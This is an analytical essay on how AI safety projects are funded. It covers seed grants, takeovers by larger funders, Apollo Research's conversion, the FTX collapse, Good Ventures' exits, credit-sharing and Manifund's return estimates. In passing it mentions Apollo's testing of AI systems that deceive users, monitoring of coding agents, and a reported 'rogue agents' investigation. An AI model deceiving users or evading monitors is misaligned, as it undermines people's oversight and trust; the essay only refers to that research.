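Joseph Bloom's career fits the theory better, although the growth was in his own role and methods. In July 2023, after he had worked independently for six months, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch made the $25,000 Manifund grant that paid for six more. According to Manifund, he used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to interpret. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders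 for one family of DeepMind's models. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

Bloom's grant achieved about as much as could be expected from a grant of its size. It helped produce public tools, an AI company collaborated with him on related work, and a government later took over paying his salary. He did not need to build an organisation or persuade a large foundation to expand one.

However, this account comes from the funder, and it does not establish whether Bloom would have found other money in 2023 or whether AISI would have hired him anyway. He had already worked independently for six months, so he might have continued without the grant. It is reasonable to credit the grant with giving him more time for research early on, but there is much less evidence that it got him the job.

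His move also has drawbacks. A government researcher may see models that outsiders cannot, and can advise officials directly, but usually has less freedom to choose research topics or criticise the government publicly. His software remains available to everyone, but someone has to maintain it.

### Government researchers move to a nonprofit

In late 2024 LTFF hoped that within three to five years governments would evaluate AI systems themselves, hire their own experts and pay for independent research. Britain was doing all three by early 2026. AISI had also hired its chief scientist, Irving, from the AI companies. It was his first government job, as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*.

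Then Irving and several colleagues left to found Resolution with the leaders of Timaeus. Philanthropy took over from government, the reverse of what Zhang had expected. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding in February 2026, and Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target if its research goes well. The founders explained at length why they had not joined an AI company, but said little about why they had left government. The scale of their plans may be one reason. Berger of Coefficient Giving has also said, in an interview reported by TNW, that the British and American institutes struggle to keep their staff.

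The departures may have weakened UK AISI's support for its grantees. AISI had told applicants to the Alignment Project that its alignment team could help shape their work and support them throughout their grants. Some of that team left for Resolution within months of the first awards. Their expertise may be more useful there, but the 60 grantees had reason to expect that help from AISI.

A government can also be an early funder. AISI paid Irving's team during the collaboration with Timaeus that helped bring about the merger, so if Manifund's $143,200 deserves credit for Resolution, British public money does too.

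### Foundation pilots and government adoption

The idea that governments will take over successful experiments is much older than AI safety. For much of the twentieth century, large American foundations paid for pilot programmes, hoping that the government would later fund them nationwide.

Emergency medicine is a fairly successful example. In the early 1970s, many American towns had no trained ambulance crews and no radio link between ambulances and hospitals. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation committed $15 million to 44 regional projects that linked emergency telephone lines, ambulances and hospitals. The federal government spent far more on regional systems under the Emergency Medical Services Systems Act of 1973, and coordinated emergency services eventually became normal across the country.

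The foundation probably helped the new systems spread faster, but the federal government was also acting on other evidence. It had started its own demonstration projects in 1972, and Congress passed the 1973 law before the foundation's projects could show results. In 1981 Congress folded the dedicated federal money into general grants to the states, which could then choose how much to spend on emergency services. Even after a successful government takeover, funding can therefore become less secure when priorities change.

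The Ford Foundation's Gray Areas programme had a more disputed outcome. From 1961 it paid for new local agencies in poor districts of cities such as Oakland and New Haven. These agencies tried to combine schooling, job training and social services that separate departments had run. The programme became a model for community action, a central part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. In 1964 Congress required the new federally funded agencies to involve poor residents as far as possible.

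The government copied the model before anyone knew how well it worked. Peter Marris and Martin Rein's study of the early projects, *Dilemmas of Social Reform* (1967), found that the agencies struggled to run careful experiments while also building political support. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped plan the War on Poverty, argued in *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969) that officials had adopted an uncertain social theory without understanding what it would do. Several mayors resented agencies that organised residents against city hall, and in 1967 Congress gave local governments more power over them. Defenders point out that hundreds of community action agencies survived and still provide services.

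The federal government expanded Gray Areas within three years, which by the simplest measure was a great success for a seed funder. But such rapid adoption gave the pilots little chance to test whether their approach worked. The same could happen in AI safety if a government, alarmed by an accident, adopted the first evaluation method that a small nonprofit had ready. USAID's innovation fund required more evidence before it paid for expansion (see "How often early grants lead to scaled projects").

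In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich, the political theorist who questioned how quickly AI fortunes would reach charity, gives a general reason for foundations to run experiments. He finds foundations hard to justify in a democracy because they let wealthy people pursue their own idea of the public good with help from tax breaks, and neither voters nor customers can remove them. But this lack of accountability also lets foundations support uncertain experiments for decades and survive the ones that fail. Companies and governments do this badly, because companies need to please customers fairly soon and elected officials have to defend visible failures at the next election.

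Reich thinks that foundations should use this freedom to discover what works and then let the public decide whether to adopt it. The public decision matters to his argument because it gives a say to people who did not choose the experiment. No such decision happens when one philanthropic funder passes a project to another. By this standard, when Coefficient Giving took over funding Timaeus, the project became a larger private experiment, and governments or AI companies' customers have yet to decide on its methods.

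His argument also only partly fits seed funds. They have the freedom he describes, but they usually pay for months of work, while he has much longer experiments in mind. Many AI safety donors also believe that they have only a few years to act, which would rule out waiting decades for a government to weigh the evidence. If they are wrong, they risk repeating the haste of Gray Areas.

### Apollo Research and its investors

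Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people using them, started with charitable money and later turned to investors. It launched in May 2023 with eight people and had about 40 by 2026. Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023, but Manifund acknowledges that Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund by then. Because the large philanthropic funder helped start Apollo and the small one joined later, Apollo is a poor example of a small fund finding a project that a large one had missed.

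In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity it had legally operated under, and becoming a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Apollo saw growing demand for its tests and research, which it thought it could not meet as a nonprofit. It also wanted to sell software that monitors AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision.

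The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, and more investors wanted to join than the round had room for. Macroscopic, which makes charitable grants as well as investments, also invested. Apollo did not announce how much it raised. Manifund guesses about $20 million and infers a roughly tenfold return on its own grants, but the amount investors put in is weak evidence of how much good those grants did.

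To protect its purpose, Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other concerns. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. He held one of the board's three votes at the time, and two mission directors on a board of six would still hold only a third. The other directors can therefore outvote them unless Apollo's rules give them a veto.

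The new company also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. As a result, some of the value that donors had paid for returned to charitable use, which is unusual in a takeover. Apollo said the nonprofit would spend its remaining money on the same mission, for example by supporting research on AI evaluation. But the original donors did not receive shares, so any later rise in Apollo's value will benefit only its shareholders.

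Investors are paying mainly for the part of Apollo that can sell products. Apollo says it will keep expanding its research, and philanthropists still fund some of that research and Apollo's work on AI governance. This division is sensible, because a government may benefit from a study of AI deception without becoming a customer. But if donors assume that investors now cover everything, research that has no buyers could lose its funding.

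Apollo also has a conflict of interest, because it evaluates leading AI companies' models and wants to sell monitoring software to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. It might hesitate to publish a finding that would upset an important customer. So far it has continued to issue public warnings. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. General testimony carries less commercial risk than a damaging report on one customer, so it is only limited evidence of independence.

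Investor funding may become more common among safety groups. The Alignment Project offers its grantees possible investment from private funders if their research has commercial uses. Another nonprofit, Luthien, also decided to become a public benefit corporation. It had joined a startup programme that accepts only for-profit organisations, and it wanted to release products for the fast-growing market in AI coding agents. It also complained that grant decisions took too long and that it was still waiting for US tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible. Apollo turned to investors after it had built a reputation and found customers, while Luthien, a younger group, was drawn to them partly because they could move faster than grantmakers.

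## What happens when the takeover fails

A project can complete a successful pilot and still find no larger funder. The funder it was counting on may go bankrupt or stop funding the field. The project may become too expensive for small funds while the large ones are still deciding. The small fund may also depend on the large funder's money, so the large funder's problems can affect both. AI safety has had all of these problems since 2022.

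### A funder goes bankrupt

For most of 2022, young projects could hope for support from two large funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February, planning to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, Fortune (2022) reported. The American Bankruptcy Institute counted 262 grants and investments as of June, worth $132 million in total, or about $500,000 on average. Only part of this was for AI safety, but grants of that size could have expanded many of the projects that LTFF had started.

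The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. The fund paid some grants in instalments, so the $160 million overstates what grantees received, though it is unclear by how much.

Large organisations could absorb such a loss, but an independent researcher living on a single grant could not. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, which put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. Its leaders told employees that they would use other resources to continue the work, according to Fortune.

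Grantees who already had their money risked losing it, because the estate of a bankrupt company can try to reclaim, or "claw back", payments that the company made before it collapsed. Lawyers for FTX's estate listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By the time an independent examiner reported in 2024, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal team. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters.

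Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed LTFF, paid the estate $26.8 million, which was everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to their *EV updates*. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, reported in its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that it had returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15 per cent of the original amount on lawyers. That left it with about 35 per cent. Its director spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal defence.

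LTFF received more applications after the collapse, just as its income was falling. EA Funds reported in 2023 that donations had declined over the previous year, partly because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had done badly. If a small fund's donors hold the same kinds of assets as a large funder's donors, the small fund is likely to be short of money when the large funder's grantees need help.

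### A funder leaves the subject

Good Ventures still had plenty of money in June 2024, when it announced that it would leave several areas. Those areas made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and it had no plans to enter new ones soon. It stressed that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". Open Philanthropy had planned to give about $700 million in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is $35 million, so a cut that is small for Good Ventures could be several times LTFF's annual budget.

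The areas included research on wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Good Ventures said its leaders wanted to concentrate on a manageable number of strategies that they believed in and had time for. One critic doubted this explanation and asked why digital minds would take up so much more of the leaders' attention than technical AI safety.

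Moskovitz gave a further reason in public comments. He thought the areas were probably valuable, but that some of them damaged his own reputation and that of the wider movement. He hoped more donors would share the cost of controversial work and the effort of defending it. Berger of Open Philanthropy pointed out in *An update from Good Ventures* that Moskovitz would still give more to Berger's favourite causes than anyone else.

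The nonprofit Rethink Priorities was among those affected. Another foundation agreed to support its work on insect welfare through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds again, and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. This was almost sixteen months after the announcement, so a project with only a year of funding left would already have closed.

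Lightcone Infrastructure also lost Good Ventures as a funder. According to Lightcone, Good Ventures would no longer fund almost any work that built up the rationality community, the network of people interested in clearer thinking that formed around LessWrong. This applied even when such work was a small part of what an organisation did and there was a good case for the rest.

The decision doesn't seem to have reflected poor results. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing useful work about what had helped them get into it. According to figures Lightcone reproduced from that survey, LessWrong cost about $46 per unit of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The survey was only one of many inputs Open Philanthropy used, and Lightcone had an incentive to choose flattering evidence. But Lightcone also reported that most of Open Philanthropy's own AI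 safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

Lightcone had lost two of its three large funders. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could not easily make up the difference, because about half of its evaluators usually had to recuse themselves as friends of Lightcone's staff. LTFF could not help either, because Lightcone's director was one of the fund's managers and Lightcone had never applied. Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. When it published its appeal, it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending at the reduced budget.

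Lightcone Infrastructure survived on donations. A later copy of its appeal shows that it had raised $1.6 million. But no new main supporter took over, and a year later its director asked the public for about $2 million more in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025).

### A project outgrows small funds

A group with five employees might cost $600,000 a year. At LTFF's average grant of about $43,000, it would need fourteen grants every year. It has to find a larger funder soon after it starts hiring, whether or not it has produced enough evidence to convince one.

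AI Safety Camp, where teams try out research projects, ran into this problem despite its long record. In January 2024 its organisers warned that they were running the ninth camp without funding and could not do so again. They raised enough money to hold a tenth in early 2025, but the appeal did not bring in a lasting main funder.

Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps promising participants publish their work, warned that its money would run out in June 2025. It raised $135,000 through Manifund, including $115,000 from regrantors. One of them, Richard Ngo, gave $100,000 because he thought hands-on experiments were probably the best way to introduce people to AI safety. Apart continued its competitions after June, but this shouldn't count as a takeover, because the rescue depended on one person with a regranting budget.

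Both organisations mainly help newcomers, whose best work may come years after they take part. Gavin Leech, another regrantor who gave to Apart, grouped it with BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and two other introductory programmes, and noted that three of those four also struggled to get institutional funding. But Coefficient Giving made its large grant to BlueDot that same year, so large funders were evidently willing to pay for this kind of work, though not at every organisation. Apart and AI Safety Camp may have made a weaker case, or a large funder may have preferred expanding one programme to supporting several.

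### A small fund depends on the large one

In August 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced that they would separate more clearly. Open Philanthropy had been providing a substantial share of the money for LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community building and related projects. It also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. Both funds' chairs worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

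Most of LTFF's money still came from other donors, but its connection to Open Philanthropy affected its decisions. Parikh, who ran EA Funds, described several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he thought necessary. Open Philanthropy's own evaluator of EA Funds agreed with him. Managers who try to predict what the large funder would like will miss many of the projects it misses.

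Both chairs agreed to step down. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer of $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It excluded the largest existing donors so that the funds would not exchange one dominant supporter for another. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy warned donors not to take the match as a strong endorsement, since the match was meant to give more weight to outsiders' opinions of the funds.

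| | LTFF | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Good grants it expected to find each month | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Expected public donations each month | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Monthly income including the match | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Monthly shortfall | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Match used by 21 December 2023 | All $3.5 million | $1.3 million |

LTFF needed $6 million in total, of which Open Philanthropy would provide at most $3.5 million in matching funds, so donors had to supply $2.5 million. That was almost $1.8 million more than EA Funds expected them to give. EA Funds calculated that another $1.27 million in donations over the six months would close the gap, but it overlooked the limit on the match.

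LTFF used up the whole match in about four months, so it must have raised at least $1.75 million from other donors. It had expected about $480,000 in that time. The Infrastructure Fund did much worse, and EA Funds expected part of that fund's match to go unused.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to continue matching donations after the six months. LTFF's giving fell sharply in 2025. The loss of Open Philanthropy's money may have contributed, but LTFF's managers were also busy with other work. Applicants seeking a first grant in 2025 were much less likely to get one from LTFF.

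### Costs short of closure

Organisations that stay open can still lose a great deal, because fundraising takes up the time of the people who know the work best. Lightcone's appeal in December 2025 was a 63-minute read, and its director had written another very long one the year before. EA Funds also expected the separation to take a lot of its staff's time. Parikh estimated that EA Funds had been spending about 100 times as long on assessing and comparing grants as on raising money.

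Staff may also leave before the money runs out, especially those who can easily find another job. One person who did safety work commented on EA Funds' announcement that they were inclined to limit it to a few hours and look for a well-paid job to fund donations. The commenter was alarmed that one person's earnings might exceed the budget then available. A grant that arrives three months after an experienced employee leaves for this reason may not bring them back.

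Delay and poor communication from a small fund can do harm too. Another commenter said their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of why they had decided to shut down the organisation AI Safety Support. The commenter gave no details, so it is unclear who was at fault.

Projects may also change their plans to suit the only funder likely to take them over. Good Ventures' rule on rationality gives an organisation a strong reason to drop rationality work, even if that work is a small and useful part of what it does. Researchers interested in digital minds had a similar reason to choose another subject after June 2024. This effect is hard to measure because no database records proposals that people decided not to write. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy took the problem seriously enough that one aim of their separation was to allow more open disagreement with Open Philanthropy.

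### Some projects should end

A project can close without the funding system having failed. If a large funder took over every project that was still running when its seed grant ended, nobody could use the funder's approval to judge which projects were good, and the funder would have less money for the best ones.

Suppose 100 projects need a larger funder and 40 of them deserve to grow. A careful funder that accepts 80 per cent of the good projects and 20 per cent of the others takes over 44, of which 32 are good. In filtering out 48 weaker projects, it also turns down 8 good ones. A funder that goes bankrupt or leaves the field closes good and bad projects alike. Up to 40 good projects may then end, and the closures provide no information about which projects were good.

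Open Philanthropy invited the FTX Future Fund's grantees to apply for funding rather than automatically replacing their grants. It promised to judge them by its usual standard while taking some account of the value of stability. It also expected to become more selective, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. The Future Fund had made its grants very quickly, and some of the projects probably needed further review.

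Even when a project should close, grantees who have time to finish a paper, publish their data and look for a job leave behind more useful work than those who learn only weeks beforehand that their salary will stop.

### Remedies

A longer runway gives a large funder more time to decide, but each extra month helps less than the one before. Suppose a pilot shows results after six months, and there is then a 10 per cent chance each month that a larger funder takes it over. With a year of funding, the project has a 47 per cent chance of being taken over before the money runs out. Another six months raises this to 72 per cent, and six more to 85 per cent. If the small funder pays for the extra time at the start, some of the money goes to pilots that fail. A longer runway would not have protected the FTX Future Fund's grantees either, because those who had received several years' money in advance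 had more for the estate to reclaim.

Final grants pay for projects to wind down in an orderly way. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*. Separately from its support for organisations, Open Philanthropy also gave $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers. Such grants use money that could have funded continuing projects on work the funder has decided not to continue. They also require a solvent funder, so the FTX Future Fund could not have offered any.

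Bridge funding keeps a project going while another funder decides whether to support it. Small funds are well suited to providing it because they can act quickly. In mid-2025, for example, three regrantors gave a total of about $18,000 to TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. Joel Becker's grant to Lyptus Research was also bridge funding, according to Manifund. If the larger grant never comes, the small fund has to choose between abandoning a project it has just rescued and funding it again.

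Bridge funding can also leave a project in debt. Jaan Tallinn and an associated organisation provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would then give only half of the next $2.58 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund or similar programmes recommended he donate to Lightcone, withholding the other $1.29 million. The arrangement let Lightcone avoid a crisis but reduced its income for years afterwards.

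Some FTX grantees still had their money but were afraid to spend it, so one commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy promise to cover any clawbacks. This might cost little if most claims never came. But another commenter explained that insurance can encourage lawsuits, because a creditor has more reason to sue if it knows a rich foundation will pay. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer such a scheme, but grantees who wanted to set aside their FTX money could apply for new grants.

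Having several medium-sized funders makes a sudden closure less likely. If each funder has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, a project with one funder has a 20 per cent chance of losing all its support, while a project with three independent funders has less than a 1 per cent chance. But the second project has a 49 per cent chance of losing at least one funder, so it will often have to cut its budget or look for a replacement. It also has more applications and reports to write, and its funders may wait for one another to commit. The calculation assumes that the funders leave for unrelated reasons, which isn't true if they share a donor or own the same kinds of assets.

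Earned income is safer from changes in donors' opinions, but only some projects can produce it. Lightcone Infrastructure bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and research programmes. In 2024 Lighthaven brought in about $1.8 million but cost $1.6 million to run, plus $1 million in interest, so it lost $800,000. Lightcone expected revenue to reach $2.6 million in 2025, enough to cover both costs. It estimated that advertising on its forum, LessWrong, would earn only about $40,000 a year, when the site cost more than $1 million to run. The venue also adds a financial risk, because Lightcone has to pay the interest even if conference organisers stop coming.

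Funders could also agree in advance on what result would bring more money. A founder would then know what to aim for, and a later funder could not keep asking for different evidence. Choosing the result is difficult, though. Under a strict agreement, Timaeus might have missed out on more money because it changed its 2024 plans as it learned more. Checking whether a project has met its target also takes staff time, which small funds lack. And the agreement is only useful if the funder who would provide the money signs it, because a small fund cannot commit Coefficient Giving to anything.

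None of these remedies works against every kind of failure. For a small fund, the most practical approach is probably to hold some money in reserve, use it for pilots that have gone well, and tell grantees early when it will not renew. This would have given projects like Apart more time to look for a larger funder, but done little for Lightcone, which needed millions of dollars a year and had already shown what it could do.

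### Larger budgets in 2026

The forecasts in Manifund's bulletin suggest that AI safety will depend somewhat less on Coefficient Giving in 2026. It supplied about 76 per cent of what the listed funders gave in 2025, and its share falls to about 61 per cent in the forecasts for 2026. To replace its donations, the other funders would have had to give about four times as much as they did in 2025, and would have to give about two and a half times as much as forecast in 2026.

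Much of this improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation's first grants in the field. Without them, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 72 per cent. Some of the other money isn't independent, since Moskovitz also contributes to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

Coefficient Giving's own total is also uncertain. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that, according to Berger, Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The plan in Manifund's bulletin implies that the rest would go to AI safety. That would leave nothing for Coefficient Giving's other programmes, so at least one of these figures is rough or counts money differently.

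Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explains that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, so Open Philanthropy began advising other donors on a larger scale. This makes a repeat of June 2024 less dangerous, because another donor may pay for work that Moskovitz and Tuna don't want to support. But if those donors rely on the same staff to choose projects, a founder the staff turn down may lose all of the donors at once.

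Someone who needs $50,000 can replace a lost grant more easily now than in 2022, but an organisation as large as Resolution would have much more difficulty. Its $160 million commitment is more than most of the other funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to spend on AI safety in a year. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to replace that money, but it controls OpenAI, and Resolution's founders wanted to stay independent of the AI companies.

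## Who gets the credit and who should pay

Having several large funders protects a project against losing one of them, but it also lets each funder wait for another to pay. Suppose a small fund gives $50,000 to a project that a foundation would otherwise have funded three months later. The project starts sooner, but apart from that, the small fund has in effect given the foundation $50,000 to spend on something else. This matters little if the two have the same priorities. But if the small fund exists to support projects that the foundation overlooks, it would have done better to save its money for one of those.

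The foundation can reason in the same way. Lightcone Commons, the platform where several funders give jointly, contrasts this with investing. Investors want to get into a good company first, because early money buys more shares per dollar. In nonprofit funding, "everyone wants to be last", since a funder who lets others pay has more money left for things only it cares about. Manifund calls the resulting standoff "funder chicken", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

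Suppose two funders each think a $50,000 project would do $80,000 worth of good. If both offer to pay, they split the cost. The table shows what each gains, measured as the good done minus its own spending.

| | Funder B pays | Funder B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Funder A pays** | A gains $55,000, B gains $55,000 | A gains $30,000, B gains $80,000 |
| **Funder A waits** | A gains $80,000, B gains $30,000 | Neither gains anything |

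Each funder does best if the other pays, and both do worst if both wait. If neither can tell what the other will do, the game has a balance point at which each pays about 55 per cent of the time, because paying and waiting then bring the same average gain. Both funders then wait about 21 per cent of the time, and a project that either would gladly have funded alone gets nothing.

There is some evidence that real funders think like this. A commenter under Manifund's post on Timaeus remembered reading that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. This recollection is second-hand and doesn't show how often projects lose money as a result. Many delays have a simpler cause, such as a shortage of staff to read applications.

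### Why credit does not add up

Suppose a project did $1 million worth of good, and would have done none if either its seed grant or a foundation's later grant had been missing. Each funder can truthfully say that its counterfactual impact was $1 million, but adding up the figures in their annual reports would give a total of $2 million.

The sum of the funders' counterfactual impacts can also be too low. If two seed funds were both ready to make the first grant, each had a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have made the grant instead. Yet the project would not exist if both had refused.

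In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit that avoids both errors. A funder's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result when it joins the funders already there, averaged over every possible order in which the funders could join.

Suppose a project needs both a seed fund and a foundation. Whichever arrives second gets all the credit, because nothing happens until both are there. Averaged over the two possible orders, each gets half.

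With two interchangeable seed funds, A and B, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the project |
|---|---|
| A, B, foundation | Foundation |
| B, A, foundation | Foundation |
| A, foundation, B | Foundation |
| B, foundation, A | Foundation |
| Foundation, A, B | Seed fund A |
| Foundation, B, A | Seed fund B |

The foundation completes the project in four of the six orders, so it gets two-thirds of the credit and each seed fund gets one-sixth. With four interchangeable seed funds, the foundation gets 80 per cent and each seed fund gets 5 per cent. When seed funders are scarcer, with one seed fund and two interchangeable foundations, the seed fund gets two-thirds. By this measure, a typical seed grant in AI safety deserved more credit in 2017, when few others were giving, than in 2026.

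With the Shapley value, the shares add up to the whole, funders who contribute equally to the result get equal shares, and a funder who adds nothing gets nothing. But someone has to decide whom to include, and that changes the shares. If the founder was necessary too, as founders usually are, the founder, the seed fund and the foundation get one-third each. Including an irreplaceable first employee cuts each share to a quarter. The method also doesn't account for how much each party paid, so a $43,000 grant and a $10 million grant can get the same credit.

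The method still requires the people dividing the credit to estimate how likely the project was to go ahead without the seed grant. If the chance was 50 per cent, the seed fund's share falls from one half to one quarter. If it was 80 per cent, the share falls to one-tenth. The seed fund therefore has an interest in a low estimate.

Shapley shares can also mislead a fund that is choosing what to support. The invented portfolio in "The expected value of a small early grant" cost $4.3 million and added $7.5 million worth of good when larger funders took over 60 per cent of its successes. Sharing the credit with those funders would cut the fund's portion to $3.75 million. The portfolio would then look like a loss, even though cancelling it would leave the world worse off. When choosing what to support, the fund should instead ask what its money changes. But if all funders ask only that question,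 they can end up waiting for one another, so they also need some agreement about who pays.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund skips the division of credit and treats its 2023 grant to Timaeus as if it had bought shares in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of that sum:

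$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

A $143,000 stake that grew 53-fold would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

The calculation uses the money a project raises as a stand-in for its value. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction were 20 per cent, raising $599,700 in 2023 would imply a value of about $3 million, and raising $32 million in 2026 would imply a value of $160 million. The ratio between the two values is the same for any constant fraction.

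The 53-fold return is generous even as an analogy with startups, because it assumes that the founders sell some of their own shares each time Timaeus raises money. A startup normally issues new shares instead, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had sold 20 per cent of itself in new shares in each of the next three years, the 2023 investors would have kept only about half of their original fraction, and their return would be about 27-fold.

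The result also depends heavily on the 20 per cent share. Manifund notes that roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but lowers the share because of the importance of Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution. A reasonable person could judge these people's contributions differently and choose a very different number. About a third of Resolution's grant also came with conditions.

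| Resolution money counted | Share credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| $160 million | 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| $160 million | 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |
| $108 million (unconditional part) | 20% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |

A more basic problem is that the early donors' return is measured by later funding, which is a cost. Resolution adds value only if it does more good than Coefficient Giving's other options. The return will be 53-fold even if Resolution discovers nothing useful, and it would have been 107-fold if the same research had needed twice as much money.

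Manifund also picked this case because it turned out so well. It suggests that Timaeus may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 "in these terms". Its regrantors had supported about 200 projects by mid-2026, and we can't learn much about a typical project from the best of 200. A fund that depends on a few large successes can count them, but it should compare them with its total spending. If all of Manifund's other regrants had achieved nothing, $7.6 million on a budget of $5.2 million would be a return of about one and a half times.

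Finally, the calculation assumes that the first donors deserve credit for everything that followed. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, claimed only that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had the founders' application, so the case resembles the one with two interchangeable seed funders, the main difference being that Manifund's money came sooner.

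A rough estimate based on Hoogland's claim gives a much smaller number. Suppose the early start put Timaeus permanently three months ahead. Its 2025 budget was about $2.5 million, or $625,000 a quarter. If its work does twice as much good as the same money would do elsewhere, three extra months are worth $625,000 after subtracting the cost. That is a little over four times what the regrantors gave, which would still make theirs an excellent grant.

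Manifund argues that a few months could be worth far more than this. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If safety work has to be ready by then, a project that starts three months earlier could matter a great deal. But a head start gained in 2023 would have to last until then, and a project can easily lose it while waiting for its next grant or trying to hire.

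### Speculation grants

Manifund's larger complaint is that a great early donation does too little to increase the donor's influence over later donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to fix this. Its main grant round is held once a year, which is too slow for many young projects, so selected individuals called speculation grantors can make quick grants between rounds from their own budgets. The fund later judges how well they chose.

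In its main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", in which evaluators called recommenders take turns directing money. They rate each additional amount separately. A recommender might think that a project's first $100,000 would do three times as much good as the average grant, and the next $200,000 only slightly more than average. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders in three tracks, one general and two devoted to fairness and freedom.

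Donors decide last. Oliver Habryka, the director of Lightcone Infrastructure, who helped build the system, explained why in a conversation with Chen. A donor can simulate what another $1 million would pay for and read the recommenders' reasoning before deciding whether to give it. This is also the main protection against funder chicken among the recommenders. If a recommender ranks a good project low because they expect somebody else to fund it, a donor who notices can send less money through that recommender.

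In a simplified example, a speculation grantor gives a project $50,000 in January, and later that year the main round decides that the project should get $300,000. $50,000 of that repays the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $250,000. If the round gives the project nothing, it keeps its $50,000 and the grantor has that much less to spend. If half of the money comes back after each round, a budget of $400,000 eventually pays for $800,000 in grants, or $1.6 million if three-quarters comes back.

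The commenter under Manifund's post pointed out that a small funder would normally avoid a project that a larger one is likely to support, but should seek such projects out if it expects to get its money back. The commenter wanted to extend repayment to Coefficient Giving. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, the small fund would receive $50,000 of the later grant.

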